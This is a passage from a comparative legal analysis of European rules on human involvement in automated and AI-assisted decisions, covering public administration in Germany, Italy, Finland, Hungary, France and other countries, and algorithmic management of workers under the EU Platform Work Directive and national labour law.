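The Italian civil code already covers much of what the limit on AI requires. Professionals must carry out their work personally and may use assistants only under their own direction and responsibility. A lawyer who sent out an unread AI draft would probably have breached that rule even without the new limit. The main new requirement is the duty to tell the client. Because it applies even to ordinary research tools, the European Commission's objections to the draft law matter most for this duty.

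### Discretion in Germany and Aragon

Germany reserves some decisions to humans indirectly, by barring their full automation. Section 35a of its general administrative procedure act allows an authority to fully automate a decision only if a legal provision permits it and the authority has neither discretion nor a "margin of appreciation". An authority has discretion if, for instance, it may choose whether to reclaim an overpayment. It has a margin of appreciation if the courts largely accept its judgement on whether a condition is met, as they often do with examiners who grade a candidate's answer.

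Some legal terms leave the authority no freedom of judgment but are still hard to program. One example in Fraenkel-Haeberle and Langer is "prevailing public interest", which the courts review in full. Some scholars want section 35a to exclude these cases too, but the history of the provision does not support this. Conversely, if circumstances leave only one lawful outcome, the authority's discretion shrinks to zero and automation may be lawful. Internal guidelines that tell officials how to use their discretion are a borderline case, because an authority that wanted to automate could be tempted to write very rigid guidelines and then argue that nothing was left for a human to decide.

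A German office that pays sickness benefit would normally follow the social code instead, where the reservation is weaker. Section 31a of the code's tenth book permits full automation as long as there is no reason for an official to handle the individual case. The tax code uses the same test for tax assessments. This test is more flexible than section 35a, but in a fully automated procedure it relies mostly on the software to detect unusual cases.

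The German states also differ. Seven of them, including Hesse and North Rhine-Westphalia, have copied section 35a. Bavaria's digital act of 2022 drops that section's restrictions and instead requires authorities to check their algorithms regularly for appropriateness, objectivity and cost-effectiveness. Bavarian authorities must also offer non-digital advice and hearings, with contact details that are easy to find, but people are not guaranteed that a human will decide their case.

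The Spanish region of Aragon prohibits automated administrative acts that require subjective criteria. Ferrari Zumbini cites Article 43 of its Law 5/2021 for this, and contrasts it with a 2019 law in Galicia that encourages public bodies to use algorithms. Aragon's wording may rule out automating more decisions than Germany's. For example, an official may have to admit a late claim if the claimant had a good reason for the delay. The official has no discretion over the outcome once they accept the reason, but judging whether the reason is good is arguably subjective. On a narrow reading of section 35a, a German authority could automate that judgement if a law permitted it, whereas an authority in Aragon probably could not.

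Neither rule restricts software that only recommends, even if the official accepts every recommendation.

### Sanctions and the Italian decrees of 2026

Most of these rules set no penalty of their own. The table shows the likely consequence of a breach and how each rule goes beyond the AI Act.

| Rule | Consequence of a breach | What it adds to the AI Act |
|---|---|---|
| Italy, administration | A court may annul the decision | A human must decide, whatever the AI system's risk level |
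| Italy, courts | The parties may appeal | A binding rule that also covers the assessment of evidence |
| France, courts | The parties may appeal | A ban on even partial reliance, for AI and other software |
| Italy, health | Ordinary liability if the patient suffers harm | A human must decide, whatever the AI system's risk level |
| France, health | Ordinary liability if the patient suffers harm | Information on the result, including for devices that are not high-risk |
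| Italy, professions | Possible professional discipline | Limits on tools that are mostly not high-risk |
| Germany, section 35a | The decision is unlawful and occasionally void | A ban on full automation with any equipment where there is discretion |
| Aragon | Probably annulment | A ban on full automation where criteria are subjective |

For Italy, the last column is based on the assumption that these sector rules still apply despite Article 3(5) of the law, which provides that the law creates no obligations beyond those in the AI Act.

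The consequences of a breach are worked out most fully in Germany. According to Fraenkel-Haeberle and Langer, scholars tend to regard an automated decision without the necessary legal basis as unlawful but not void. The breach counts as a procedural error, so it may have no effect if the outcome would obviously have been the same. The authority cannot repair the decision by having an official approve it later, and has to start a new procedure. If the case required discretion, the flaw is more serious because nobody weighed the options, and the decision may be void. Sector-specific laws can depart from section 35a, so its main purpose is to make parliament think before it authorises full automation.

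Italy's parliament also delegated further rules to the government, which met its October 2026 deadline by adopting two decrees under Article 24 of the law. Sky TG24's *Governo, ok Cdm a decreti su IA. Piantedosi* (2026) reports that ministers gave both preliminary approval on 10 June. Legislative Decree 160 of 9 September, on policing and liability, took effect on 30 September. According to Studio Cataldi's *L'attuazione italiana dell'AI Act*, Legislative Decree 179 of 7 October was published in the official gazette the next day and took effect on 23 October. This second decree seems to be the final version of the Senato della Repubblica's *Schema di decreto legislativo recante adeguamento della normativa nazionale* (2026), a July draft on the powers of national authorities and the use of AI in training.

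The decree on liability is the more relevant one for reserved decisions. A month before its adoption, *Intelligenza artificiale, arrivano i primi reati specifici* (Troccoli, 2026) described plans for new offences, with prison terms of up to ten years, for people who develop, modify or use high-risk AI without adequate safeguards. According to Studio Cataldi's *Dal rischio algoritmico al reato-presupposto*, companies can now be liable too, for offences that include omitting safety measures. These offences appear to punish unsafe systems, not the absence of a human decision. A handler who signs refusals without reading them would probably not commit one if the software had every required safeguard.

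The civil rules may help claimants more, because courts presume that a breach caused the damage, according to NT+ Diritto's *Intelligenza artificiale, dal 30 settembre nuove regole su responsabilità e riconoscimento facciale* (2026). This presumption could decide many cases, since it is usually very hard to prove that a more careful check would have changed the result. Fragala, in *Italy's AI framework*, adds that companies must be able to show, with complete and current documents, that their safeguards work. A written policy that a human reviews every output would then not be enough if the records showed that each review took only a few seconds.

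In remarks quoted by Sky TG24, Interior Minister Matteo Piantedosi said that AI supports police work but never replaces human decisions, and that this principle applies throughout the decree.

### Responsible but not in control

A law that only declares a human responsible may leave that person to take the blame for mistakes they had no power to prevent. The researcher Madeleine Clare Elish coined the term "moral crumple zone" for this. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. Similarly, the person nearest to an automated system absorbs the blame for its failures, which protects the system and its builders.

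The director bought the software and set the caseload, and the supplier determined what appears on the screen, but Article 14 of the Italian law makes the person who uses the AI "solely responsible". If a refusal turns out to be wrong, the director can cite that phrase to blame the handler, who has 72 seconds for each file.

Defenders of Article 14 can answer that "responsible" need not mean liable for damages. Italian administrative law has long assigned each procedure to a named official, the *responsabile del procedimento*, who must see it through. Article 14 may mean only that this role must go to a person rather than software. In general, Italian officials are also personally liable to citizens only for intent or gross negligence, so the handler would rarely have to pay for an honest mistake made under time pressure. A reprimand or a bad appraisal is more likely, and Article 14 does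 not prevent either.

Responsibility gives the handler grounds to demand control. A handler who must answer for a refusal can reasonably insist on seeing the file, and the office has little basis to object, because the same article obliges it to respect the handler's decision-making power and provide training. The Council of State's transparency condition also supports the handler's demand, since an office that must explain its algorithm to any citizen can hardly keep it secret from its own staff.

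How convincing this is depends on who holds the responsibility. Judges can exercise it fully, because they are independent and no manager may order them to follow an output. Senior doctors can often refuse to rely on a device they distrust. The objection is largely correct for people such as benefits handlers on temporary contracts, who have much less power to resist. The Italian article gives these handlers no right to refuse an impossible caseload and sets no penalty for an office that skips the training.

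The French law on medical AI shows one way to meet it, by placing duties on the designers and giving the doctor access to the data. The AI Act's requirements for overseers will also help from December 2027, but they apply only to high-risk systems, while the Italian article covers every AI system in public administration. An official who uses a low-risk tool, such as one that translates claimants' letters, will therefore be solely responsible for the decision, supported only by the Italian law's general commitment to training and organisation.

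## Where national law allows decisions with no human involved

The GDPR has an exception that lets national law allow decisions with no human involved, and tax offices, traffic authorities and benefits agencies use it widely. Of the eleven EU countries that Jančát surveyed, eight had a legal basis for fully automated administrative decisions. France, Germany, Hungary, Spain and Sweden had general rules covering most administrative procedures. Austria, Estonia and Latvia allowed such decisions only in particular fields, mainly tax, social security, student grants and fines.

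When software alone refuses a claim, people can still control the outcome by writing the rules beforehand and by reconsidering the case if the claimant objects. Countries that permit full automation differ greatly in how strictly they regulate both steps.

### Sweden's single sentence

Sweden has almost no special requirements for automated decisions. Section 28 of its Administrative Procedure Act, in force since July 2018, allows an authority to make a decision through one official, several officials together, or automatically. The section does not exclude cases that involve discretion, and it gives nobody a right to human involvement.

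Swedish authorities had been automating decisions since the 1970s without such a provision, first in the transport administration and later in student finance, tax and social security. Jančát explains that lawmakers wanted procedural law to be technologically neutral, so that the same duties apply whether a person or a machine decides. They added the provision only to remove doubt and to avoid writing a separate permission into every special law.

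Neutrality still protects claimants. A Swedish office must establish the facts and give sufficient reasons for a refusal, so if its software cannot produce those reasons in a complicated case, an official has to decide it. Austria's Supreme Administrative Court similarly held in 1985 that a computer's limited ability to produce reasons does not excuse poor reasoning.

But some older duties don't suit fully automated decisions. A Swedish decision must identify the official responsible for it, even if no official took part. The GDPR also requires the authorising law to contain safeguards, and Sweden's single sentence, which sets no conditions, contains hardly any. The University of Helsinki's *Digital administration turns citizens into quality controllers* reports that the Swedish approach soon proved too simple and needed repair, though it does not specify the defects.

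An equally brief provision in Poland has had the opposite effect. Since 2021 the country's procedural code has let authorities settle matters with automatically generated documents that carry an electronic seal in place of a signature. Polish scholars and authorities have mostly concluded that this does not permit full automation, although read literally it does, partly because the code contains no safeguards that would satisfy the GDPR.

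### How wrong tax letters led to a Finnish law

Finland, too, automated decisions before dealing with the legal basis. By 2019 its tax administration was sending about 300,000 reminders a year over missing returns and issuing more than 112,000 decisions on estimated tax, with a 25 per cent surcharge, without anyone handling the individual cases.

Suksi's *Lagbundenhetskravet vid automatiserat beslutsfattande i myndighetsverksamhet enligt finsk rätt* describes two of the errors that followed. In one case, a taxpayer's return contained a contradiction about the type of tax. When several automated requests for clarification did not resolve it, the software charged the person tax they had already paid, plus a 20 per cent surcharge and a late-payment penalty. The tax office cancelled the charge only after the taxpayer asked for a review. In the other case, 11,000 farmers and other primary producers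 received baseless letters threatening them with estimated tax and surcharges. According to the tax office, none of them had to pay.

Maija Sakslin, a deputy to the parliamentary ombudsman, who checks whether authorities obey the law, ruled on both cases on 20 November 2019. Taxpayers who called the number on their letter reached staff who had played no part in the decision. The tax statutes allowed automation in investigating a case but not in deciding it, so the procedure lacked the legal basis that the Finnish constitution requires. Sakslin called for precise legislation on which cases a machine may decide and how authorities should publish their algorithms in a form ordinary people understand.

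In April 2021 the Chancellor of Justice, Tuomas Pöysti, reached a similar conclusion about Kela, the agency that pays most Finnish social benefits. Kela admitted that its legal basis was not clear enough. Pöysti did not suspect Kela of failing its customers, so his objection did not depend on any payment being wrong.

Finland could not simply copy Sweden's sentence, because its constitution makes each civil servant personally answerable for official acts, including under criminal law. *ADM in Public Administration in Finland and Hungary* (Mäntylä, Barta and Karjalainen, 2025) describes two attempts to work around this requirement. The tax office held the "owners" of each automated process liable, and the immigration service proposed to hold a manager liable. The ombudsman's office and Parliament's Constitutional Law Committee rejected these solutions as too indirect or artificial. If nobody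 decides the individual claim, officials have to answer for work they actually do, such as writing the rules and testing the software.

The pressure came from these bodies, which is typical of the region. A study for the Nordic Council of Ministers found that courts play little part in controlling digital administration in the Nordic and Baltic countries, and that the Nordic ombudsmen take the lead.

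### Rules beforehand and a human afterwards

The resulting law took effect on 1 May 2023, with 18 months for authorities to adapt existing systems. The text in Suomen säädöskokoelma's *Laki hallintolain muuttamisesta* (2023), part of Finland's official statute series, allows an authority to issue a decision that no person has checked or approved if it meets these conditions:

1. Nothing in the case calls for case-by-case consideration, or an official or other case handler has already assessed whatever does.
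2. The software follows processing rules that the authority drew up in advance from the applicable law.
3. An individual who is the subject of the decision can demand a review of every part of it, free of charge, from the same authority or one that shares responsibility for the data. This condition does not apply if the decision simply grants a request that concerns nobody else.
4. A person handles the review, because the law does not allow software to decide it.
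5. The decision discloses that it was automated and where to find the authority's formal decision to start using the procedure.

The second half of the first condition considerably widens the law's scope. An official at the benefits office can assess whether an illness prevents someone from working, and the software then calculates the benefit and sends out the decision. The official has used judgement on the difficult question, but nobody reviews the result before it reaches the claimant.

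The second condition excludes machine learning from the decision itself, as the government's explanatory notes confirm. According to Mäntylä and colleagues, learning systems may still be used for supporting tasks.

A companion law requires authorities preparing automated decisions to document their rules clearly enough to prove that the rules are legal, show how they have prevented unlawful discrimination, and monitor the quality of the results. They must also record who is responsible for each task. Employees who are not civil servants, such as some software developers, bear the same criminal liability as officials when they do this work. Spain's requirements are milder. Before an authority automates a procedure, it must designate the bodies responsible for programming, quality control and any appeals.

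Finnish agencies now publish a deployment decision for each automated procedure. One such decision, KEHA Centre's *Automated decision-making* (14 October 2024), introduces automatic employment statements, which concern people's unemployment security, for the start and end of a job search. Traficom, the transport and communications agency, tells customers that it uses no learning AI in automated decisions and that an official will consider the matter if they ask for a review.

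Parliament did not accept every criticism. In 2019 the Chancellor of Justice's office had objected that a Kela decision did not name anyone the recipient could ask about it. Under the new law, automated decisions must still give contact details but need not name such a person.

Finland also allows exceptions to human review. Under Suomen säädöskokoelma's *Laki verotusmenettelystä annetun lain muuttamisesta* (2023), the tax office has been able to decide some review requests automatically since January 2024, mainly when it accepts the taxpayer's new claim or evidence. That is easy to defend, since few people would want a human to review a decision in their favour. It is harder to defend the rule that lets software refuse an individual more time to file a return even where no free review is available. Finnish Customs also automates some reviews, but it does not automate sanctions.

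### Hungary's 24-hour procedure

Hungary has three decision procedures, with deadlines of 24 hours for an automatic decision, eight days for a summary one and sixty days for a full one. The summary procedure is for straightforward cases that still need human judgment. It remains the most common because authorities often lack the technology for automatic decisions.

If someone applies electronically, software may decide the case as long as:

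- the decision requires no discretion,
- the authority has the data in machine-readable form or can fetch them automatically,
- no other party has opposing interests, and
- no special law forbids automation.

If someone applies in another way, such as at a counter, an act or government decree must expressly allow automation, and the authority must have all the data when they apply. Excluding cases with opposing parties makes sense because software can look up a date of birth in a register but can't easily judge which of two separated parents is telling the truth about where a child lives. Besides certificates and register entries, Hungary uses the procedure for maternity benefits, some travel costs for medical treatment, and traffic fines based on camera images.

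If the law excludes an appeal against an automatic decision, people have five days after notification to demand that the authority re-examine the case under the full procedure. Mäntylä and colleagues consider this inadequate by Finnish standards, because the Finnish constitution would not allow re-examination by the authority as the only remedy.

The five-day deadline is also short for someone who may not know that software made the decision. Hungary's digital services act requires authorities to disclose this, but its general procedure act does not. Under data protection law, people can ask about the method and criteria, but five days leave little time to get an answer and act on it.

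### Explanations in France and Latvia

French law permits automated decisions on most administrative matters, but under strict conditions. Article 47 of the 1978 data protection law bars automated decisions based on sensitive data, including health data, and does not let software alone decide an administrative appeal, in which someone asks the administration to reconsider a decision. The authority must also control the algorithm and its development well enough to explain in detail how the algorithm handled the person's case.

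The Constitutional Council upheld these rules on 12 June 2018 in decision 2018-765 DC. It reasoned that an authority cannot explain a decision if the software has changed its own rules without anyone checking the change. A self-learning algorithm therefore cannot be the sole basis of an individual decision unless people control it. This restriction is narrower than Finland's exclusion of machine learning. A French authority could presumably train a model, stop it from learning further, examine it and then use it, if the authority could explain the results. Jančát reports that, in practice, the conditions have discouraged full automation and partly automated procedures prevail.

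The ban on sensitive data affects the benefits office more than the ruling on algorithms does. Sickness claims usually contain a diagnosis or a doctor's certificate, so a French office could not let software alone refuse a claim on medical grounds, even if the rules were simple and well documented.

Latvia has automated decisions in a much smaller area but grants stronger rights there. Its Administrative Liability Act allows automated penalties in two situations: when a camera records certain traffic offences, and when someone files a tax declaration or annual report late or fails to file it. Since 2025 the penalty notice has had to come with an explanation of the data and the system, the system's influence on the decision, and the people involved in creating it. The recipient can also ask the authority to explain the decision orally or in writing.

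Anyone fined this way has a month to appeal, and an automated system is not allowed to decide the appeal. If nobody appeals, the authority can still annul an unlawful fine on its own initiative, which helps drivers who paid without checking. These rights do not apply to other automated decisions, such as Latvia's property tax notices.

### Facts that the machine would miss

German law has a safeguard that applies before an automated decision, whereas a right to review helps only afterwards, when a payment may already have stopped. An authority that uses automatic equipment to issue decisions must take into account any facts a person reports that matter to their case and that the automated procedure would not have detected. The general procedure act, the tax code and the social code all contain a version of this duty. Tax returns, for example, must have a field for information that the taxpayer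 thinks an official should consider.

Separately from its limit on automating discretion, Germany requires the authority to consider relevant facts that a claimant reports. A rule may leave no choice of outcome and still depend on a fact that no database contains. Suppose the benefits office reduces payments to people who live with a partner, and the population register still lists a partner who moved out last month. If a claimant in Germany reports the move, the office must consider it. The duty does not help people who don't realise that the fact matters. Jančát also reports doubts about whether German law contains all the safeguards that the GDPR requires.

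The table compares the main conditions.

| Country | What software may decide alone | Main protection for the person |
|---|---|---|
| Sweden | Administrative decisions in general | The same rights as with a human decision |
| Finland | Cases with no individual consideration left to do | Free human review, with exceptions in tax and customs |
| Hungary | Cases without discretion or opposing parties | Appeal or, if there is none, a full procedure on request |
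| Latvia | Certain traffic and filing penalties | Explanation with the notice and human review |
| France | Most individual decisions, but not on sensitive data | Detailed explanation and a human decision on appeal |
| Germany | Cases that the procedural codes allow | Duty to consider facts that the machine would miss |

### A late claim in Finland and Hungary

Suppose people must claim sickness benefit within 30 days of falling ill. A claimant applies on day 34, after a month in hospital, and the software refuses the claim because it is late.

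In Finland, software may lawfully refuse a late claim only if the statute treats the deadline as strict. If the office may accept a late claim for good reason, a person has to consider the reason first, so the software should pass the file to a handler. After an automated refusal, the claimant normally has 30 days to request a free review. The reviewer must apply the same deadline, so they can correct a wrongly recorded date but can't excuse the delay.

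In Hungary, too, the software may refuse the claim only if the deadline leaves the office no discretion. The refusal must come within 24 hours. If the law provides for an appeal, the claimant is in much the same position as in Finland. If it does not, they have five days to demand the full procedure. Someone back in hospital for a week with the illness that delayed the claim could easily miss that deadline and lose the human review.

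Finland and Hungary would probably not accept a refusal based on the office's fraud score if the score comes from machine learning. Finland requires automated decisions to follow rules written in advance. Hungary excludes decisions that involve discretion, and scholars cited by Mäntylä and colleagues interpret this as ruling out AI as well. The law is less clear on the automatic payment of claims that the score does not flag. Each payment may follow written rules, but the score determines which claims no official will read, and it is not obvious that Finnish law treats that selection as part of the decision.

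### Fast, equal and sometimes wrong

The best argument for automation is speed. A claimant who needs the money for rent gains more from a correct payment tomorrow than from one an official approves in six weeks. The Legal Register Centre, a Finnish justice agency, says on its page *Automated decision-making* that automation gives staff more time for cases that need individual consideration, and that a human handles any case that does not meet the conditions for automation. This also helps claimants with complicated cases, as long as the office does not cut the staff whose time it has saved.

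The other main argument is equal treatment. Two handlers may judge the same late claim differently, and one handler may be stricter at the end of a long day, whereas fixed rules produce the same result every time. The Finnish government made this argument for its law but acknowledged that discriminatory effects can be hard to recognise in a rule. Fixed rules also repeat any error they contain. A careless official might have sent a few dozen baseless letters before a colleague noticed, while the tax office's software sent them to 11,000 people. But an authority that finds such an error can identify everyone affected and correct their cases together.

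Critics fear that citizens will be left to find the errors in automated decisions. Researchers at the University of Helsinki read all the statements submitted while Finland was drafting its law. They found the views of citizens "conspicuously absent" and concluded that the process served mainly to preserve automation that authorities already had. Citizens are still expected to complain when a decision is wrong, which is difficult if they do not understand how the authority reached it. People also tend to trust computers, so they may complain less as the systems become more complex, in which case fewer errors will come to light.

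The researchers support this with an argument about how people behave, not with figures comparing complaints about automated and human decisions. The tax cases fit the argument fairly well, since the taxpayer who was charged twice had to ask for a review before anyone corrected the error. Finland's duty to monitor quality partly answers the criticism, because authorities must look for errors themselves. Austria reduces the burden by letting people who receive certain automated traffic penalties object without giving reasons, which cancels the penalty and starts an ordinary procedure. A benefits office could let refused claimants do the same, so that they could get a person to look at the file without first finding the software's mistake.

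### Discretion turned into published rules

Finnish law, Hungarian law and Germany's general procedure act all bar software from making discretionary decisions, but it can be hard to tell which decisions are discretionary. Mäntylä and colleagues point out that Finnish authorities themselves judge which cases count as routine, and that a statute's wording does not always make clear whether it leaves room for choice. Programmers also make choices when they turn a statute into code. If a benefit depends on whether the claimant lives alone, someone must decide how the software treats a claimant whose partner stays four nights a week. That person is making a judgement that applies to thousands of people, possibly without realising it.

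Estonia's current laws allow automated decisions on some taxes, environmental fees and unemployment insurance, but not where an official must use discretion. A 2022 bill would add general rules on automated decisions to the administrative procedure act. Under the bill, software could normally decide a case only if the facts were properly established and the case required neither discretion nor the interpretation of vague terms. Software could also decide cases involving discretion or vague terms if the authority had published the algorithm and a document precisely defining the term or how it uses its discretion. The bill excludes algorithms that can change their own parameters.

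The Czech bill is simpler and would allow an authority to perform any procedural step automatically unless this conflicted with the nature of the matter, the protection of the people concerned or the public interest. Officials would still make discretionary decisions and decide appeals. Unlike the Estonian bill, the Czech bill contains no special safeguards for the people affected.

Neither bill had become law by September 2025, according to Jančát. The Czech bill had reached its third reading shortly before a general election, and Czech bills lapse if the lower house has not dealt with them before its term ends.

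Under Estonia's exception, the benefits office could publish a rule that a hospital stay of at least three days excuses a delay of up to two weeks. The software could then check hospital records and accept the claim filed on day 34. Claimants would know in advance what counts, and a court could examine the rule, whereas human handlers often follow internal guidelines that claimants may never see. But the software would refuse someone who filed late because their home burned down, since nobody thought of fires when writing the rule. A handler with discretion would probably have accepted that claim.

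So "no discretion" is workable only as a test of whether people can settle a question fairly for everyone in advance. They often can for a tax rate or a filing date. Where they cannot foresee all the circumstances, a published rule is predictable but may not fit an unusual case. The Estonian bill would allow for such cases by letting people challenge an automated decision on the ground that the authority had ignored relevant circumstances. This would help the claimant whose home burned down only if the official hearing the challenge were free to depart from the published rule.

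## Human control over automated management at work

Software now allocates shifts, rates employees and sets pay, and delivery and taxi apps use it to suspend workers' accounts. The OECD, as quoted in MindLounge's *Is the algorithm your boss?* (2026), calls this algorithmic management, meaning the use of software to automate all or part of tasks that managers used to do. Couriers depend on the app for every job, so they deal with such software far more often than a benefits claimant, who may encounter an office's system once a year.

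A handheld scanner in a warehouse can record how long each worker takes to find an item. Software can then compare the times with a target, warn anyone who falls behind and recommend dismissal after the third warning. SmarterArticles' *No Robo Bosses Act* (2026) cites a 2018 letter in which a lawyer for Amazon told the US labour regulator that the company's system "automatically generates any warnings or terminations regarding quality or productivity". Amazon denied that it dismissed anyone automatically and said that supervisors could override the system.

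Such tools have spread beyond apps and warehouses. *Algorithmic Bosses Need Workers at the Negotiating Table* (Aloisi and De Stefano, 2026) cites a survey in which 42 per cent of EU employers used AI for staffing decisions, although nearly half distrusted it for that purpose.

### Why states have more room here

The AI Act treats many automated management systems as high-risk, including those that select applicants, evaluate staff or influence dismissals. From December 2027, employers who use them will have to meet the usual oversight duties. Article 26(7) also requires employers to tell the affected workers and their representatives before they start using a high-risk system at the workplace. The Act does not give workers the right to have a human decide on a dismissal.

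National parliaments can add such a right with less legal risk than in other fields, because Article 2(11) expressly lets them protect workers better. The EU treaties also support stricter national rules. The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2831* (2024), known as the Platform Work Directive, is based on the treaty articles on social policy and data protection. Under the social policy article, Article 153 TFEU, the EU may set only minimum requirements for working conditions, and states may go further. A national rule on dismissals therefore avoids most of the argument about full harmonisation that surrounded Italy's rules for lawyers.

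Article 2(11) refers only to workers, however, so its value to a genuinely self-employed courier is doubtful.

### What the Platform Work Directive requires

The directive covers companies that organise work through an app or website, such as Uber and Deliveroo. About 43 million people in the EU work this way, according to *EU Delays on Gig Worker Rights Leave Millions Without Protection* (Simet and Bacciarelli, 2026). The directive makes it easier for them to prove that they are employees. It also regulates algorithmic management, and most of these rules also protect people who really are self-employed.

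Platforms must disclose their automated systems in writing. According to the National Law Review, workers must receive this information by their first working day, before any change that affects their working conditions, and whenever they ask. Job applicants must receive it before the platform uses such a system to select them.

Article 10 requires the platform to evaluate, at least every two years and with workers' representatives involved, how individual decisions made or supported by its systems affect the people who work for it. It must have enough staff to do this, and they must have the competence, training and authority to override the software. If the staff find a high risk of discrimination or a breach of someone's rights, the platform must take steps to prevent such decisions in future, which can mean changing the system or switching it off.

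The directive's wording on competence, training and authority closely resembles the AI Act's. Unlike the AI Act, the directive also protects overseers from dismissal and other reprisals for doing this work. That protection could matter a great deal to an employee who has to tell the company that its dispatch system is unfair.

Under Article 10(5), only a human may decide to restrict, suspend or terminate a person's account or contract, or make any other decision that harms them equally. Unlike Article 22 of the GDPR, this rule has no exceptions for contracts or consent.

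Under Article 11, workers can demand an explanation of any decision that an automated system took or supported, and can discuss it with an authorised contact person. For a suspension or a refusal to pay, the platform must give written reasons by the day the decision takes effect. If the worker asks for a review, the platform has two weeks to reply. It must correct a decision that infringed the worker's rights or, if that is impossible, pay compensation.

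Suppose an app flags a courier for letting a friend use the account. A person has to decide whether to suspend the account, and the courier gets the reasons that day. But the platform need not restore the account during the review, so an innocent courier may lose two weeks' income. The software could instead leave the account open and offer the courier fewer jobs. Whether that is harmful enough to require a human decision will probably depend on how much income the courier loses and how easily they can prove the loss.

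### What Uber's reviewers did

The directive does not define a decision "taken by a human being". The best guides so far are three GDPR judgments that the Amsterdam Court of Appeal gave on 4 April 2023, two against Uber and one against Ola, an Indian ride-hailing company. Drivers from Britain and Portugal brought one of the Uber cases after the company closed their accounts for alleged fraud. They sued in Amsterdam because Uber runs its European business from there.

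Uber denied that it had dismissed the drivers automatically. It said that its software searched for patterns that suggested fraud, but that a specialist team in Kraków then investigated, and two team members had to agree before Uber closed an account. In March 2021 the court of first instance accepted this and held that the decisions were not solely automated.

The appeal court, however, found that Uber had failed to show that the reviewers' involvement was much more than symbolic. The company had not made clear what qualifications and knowledge the reviewers had, and the drivers had not had a chance to discuss the accusations with them in person. Having two reviewers did not solve this, because if both see the same fraud signals and neither hears the driver, the second is likely to repeat the first one's mistake.

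As in the later SCHUFA judgment, the court considered the reviewers' real influence rather than their formal place in the procedure. The burden of proof also matters, because only Uber knew what happened in Kraków, and drivers would rarely win if they had to show that reviewers in another country had read their files carelessly.

The court ordered Uber to explain the logic behind the decisions and rejected the objection that this would expose trade secrets. In the Ola case, it held that drivers were entitled to information about the company's automated use of their data, including a score for how likely they were to commit fraud. Enforcement was slow, and in October 2023 the Amsterdam District Court ordered Uber to pay €584,000 because it still had not given two of the drivers the information.

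These drivers won an explanation years after they had lost their accounts. Under the directive, a driver in the same position would have a right to a human decision from the start. A platform could still say that two people in Kraków had approved the decision, and a court would have to examine their work much as the Amsterdam judges did. The written reasons would help, because reviewers who never looked at a case will struggle to give specific ones.

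### Who met the deadline

Member states had until 2 December 2026 to write the directive into national law. Only four met the deadline (Stawiska, 2026, *Only four EU countries met the deadline to implement law protecting delivery*, EUobserver). They were Estonia, Italy, Lithuania and Slovakia (Haász, 2026, *Csak négy ország tett eleget határidőre az ételfutárok, taxisok és csomagszállítók védelmét*). Bulgaria, Czechia and Sweden had partly complied, while Malta and Cyprus already had laws on the employment status of platform workers.

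Greece came very close to meeting the deadline. Its parliament voted on the transposing law on 1 December (Florou, *Κεραμέως*, 2026), and EUobserver may have left Greece out because the law was not yet in force. Germany was much further behind. A month before the deadline, Bronowicka and Kocher's *Employees without Employers* (2026) reported that the Bundesrat, which represents the German states, had recently had to ask the government for a draft. Poland also missed the deadline (Interia, *Minął unijny termin. Polsce grożą dotkliwe kary*, 2026).

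A directive does not by itself impose duties on private companies, so a courier in Warsaw cannot sue a platform for breaching Article 10(5). Polish courts must interpret existing law in line with the directive as far as they can, but they cannot create a duty that no Polish law contains. Until parliament passes a law implementing the directive, the courier has to rely on Article 22 of the GDPR, as the Uber drivers did.

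### Spain and Germany: rights for works councils

The directive does not protect the warehouse worker in the first example, who has an ordinary employer. Several states passed laws for such workers before the AI Act, mostly by giving them or their representatives a right to information.

Spain's 2021 law on delivery riders presumes that they are employees, but it also added a paragraph to the Workers' Statute that applies to companies in every sector. The employer must tell the works council, which employees elect to represent them, which parameters, rules and instructions an algorithm or AI system follows if it affects decisions on working conditions, hiring or keeping a job.

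The Spanish duty goes well beyond the AI Act's notice that a high-risk system is in use. It also covers simple formulas that are not AI, and it took effect six years before the Act's duties will. In the warehouse, the works council would learn that the software counts seconds per item but does not account for the distance to the shelf, and could then object that the target penalizes workers in the far aisles. But the provision does not oblige the company to change anything, and it gives nothing to workers without elected representatives.

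Such information can reveal discrimination, as a court case from Italy shows. In December 2020 a court in Bologna examined how Deliveroo ranked riders for access to shifts. Late cancellations lowered a rider's score whatever the reason, so riders who were ill or on strike lost points just like those who had no good reason to cancel. The court found this discriminatory. It could happen without any manager intending it, and a rider who saw only the final ranking could hardly have discovered it.

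German works councils have more power. Since 1972 employers have needed the works council's agreement to introduce technical equipment that monitors employees' behaviour or performance, and the courts apply this to any equipment capable of such monitoring. If the two sides cannot agree, a conciliation committee with a neutral chair decides. The warehouse could not legally switch on its scanner targets until the council agreed or the committee decided in its favour.

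In 2021 Germany amended the Works Constitution Act to cover AI. Employers must inform the works council in good time when they plan to use AI in work processes. The council's existing say over guidelines for hiring, transfers and dismissals also applies when AI draws them up. When the council has to assess an AI system, the law now presumes that it needs an expert, so the council no longer has to show that one is necessary. The employer pays the expert, but the employer and the council must still agree on the person and the fee.

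A works council's veto over monitoring equipment depends on whether the employer can access the data. In January 2024 the Hamburg Labour Court refused to stop a company from letting staff use ChatGPT through private accounts in their browsers. The employer could not access the data, so the works council had no veto.

German law does not expressly reserve dismissals to humans, but other rules have nearly the same effect. A dismissal is void unless someone with authority signs it on paper, and the employer must first consult the works council if there is one. A signature is weak evidence that a human made the decision, but a works council can seek stronger safeguards in negotiations, such as an agreement that nobody receives a warning because of a score alone.

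### Italy and Greece: rights for each worker

Italy requires employers to inform workers individually. A 2022 decree obliged them to disclose automated systems used for hiring, assigning tasks, evaluating performance or ending a contract. The information includes the system's logic and main parameters, its accuracy, and the measures for correcting it. Employers must also give it to workers' union representatives.

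In May 2023 the government limited this duty to fully automated systems and exempted trade secrets. Employers now have an incentive to try to avoid the duty by having a supervisor confirm each output, and the same incentive weakens Article 22 of the GDPR.

Article 11 of Italy's AI law, Law 132/2025, requires AI used at work to be safe, reliable and transparent and to respect human dignity. Employers must tell workers that they use AI, but only "in the cases and in the manner" set by the older rules. Read literally, this wording carries over the 2023 restriction, so employers would not have to disclose software that only recommends whom to dismiss. Unlike the articles on judges and public administration, Article 11 does not reserve any decision, even dismissal, for a human.

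Greece's Law 4961/2022 requires private companies to inform each employee or applicant concerned before first using an AI system that affects decisions on hiring, working conditions or evaluation. The company must disclose at least the parameters behind the decision and make sure that the system does not discriminate. The law covers systems that only influence a decision, so having a supervisor confirm the decision does not exempt the company.

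The new Greek law of December 2026 goes further for platform workers. A person must take any decision to restrict, suspend or end an account or contract, as the directive requires. Newpost's *Εργασία στις πλατφόρμες* (2026) reports that platforms must also consult workers' representatives before introducing or substantially changing a system, and that the labour inspectorate and the data protection authority will carry out joint inspections.

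| Rule | Who can rely on it | Right to information | Right to a human decision |
|---|---|---|---|
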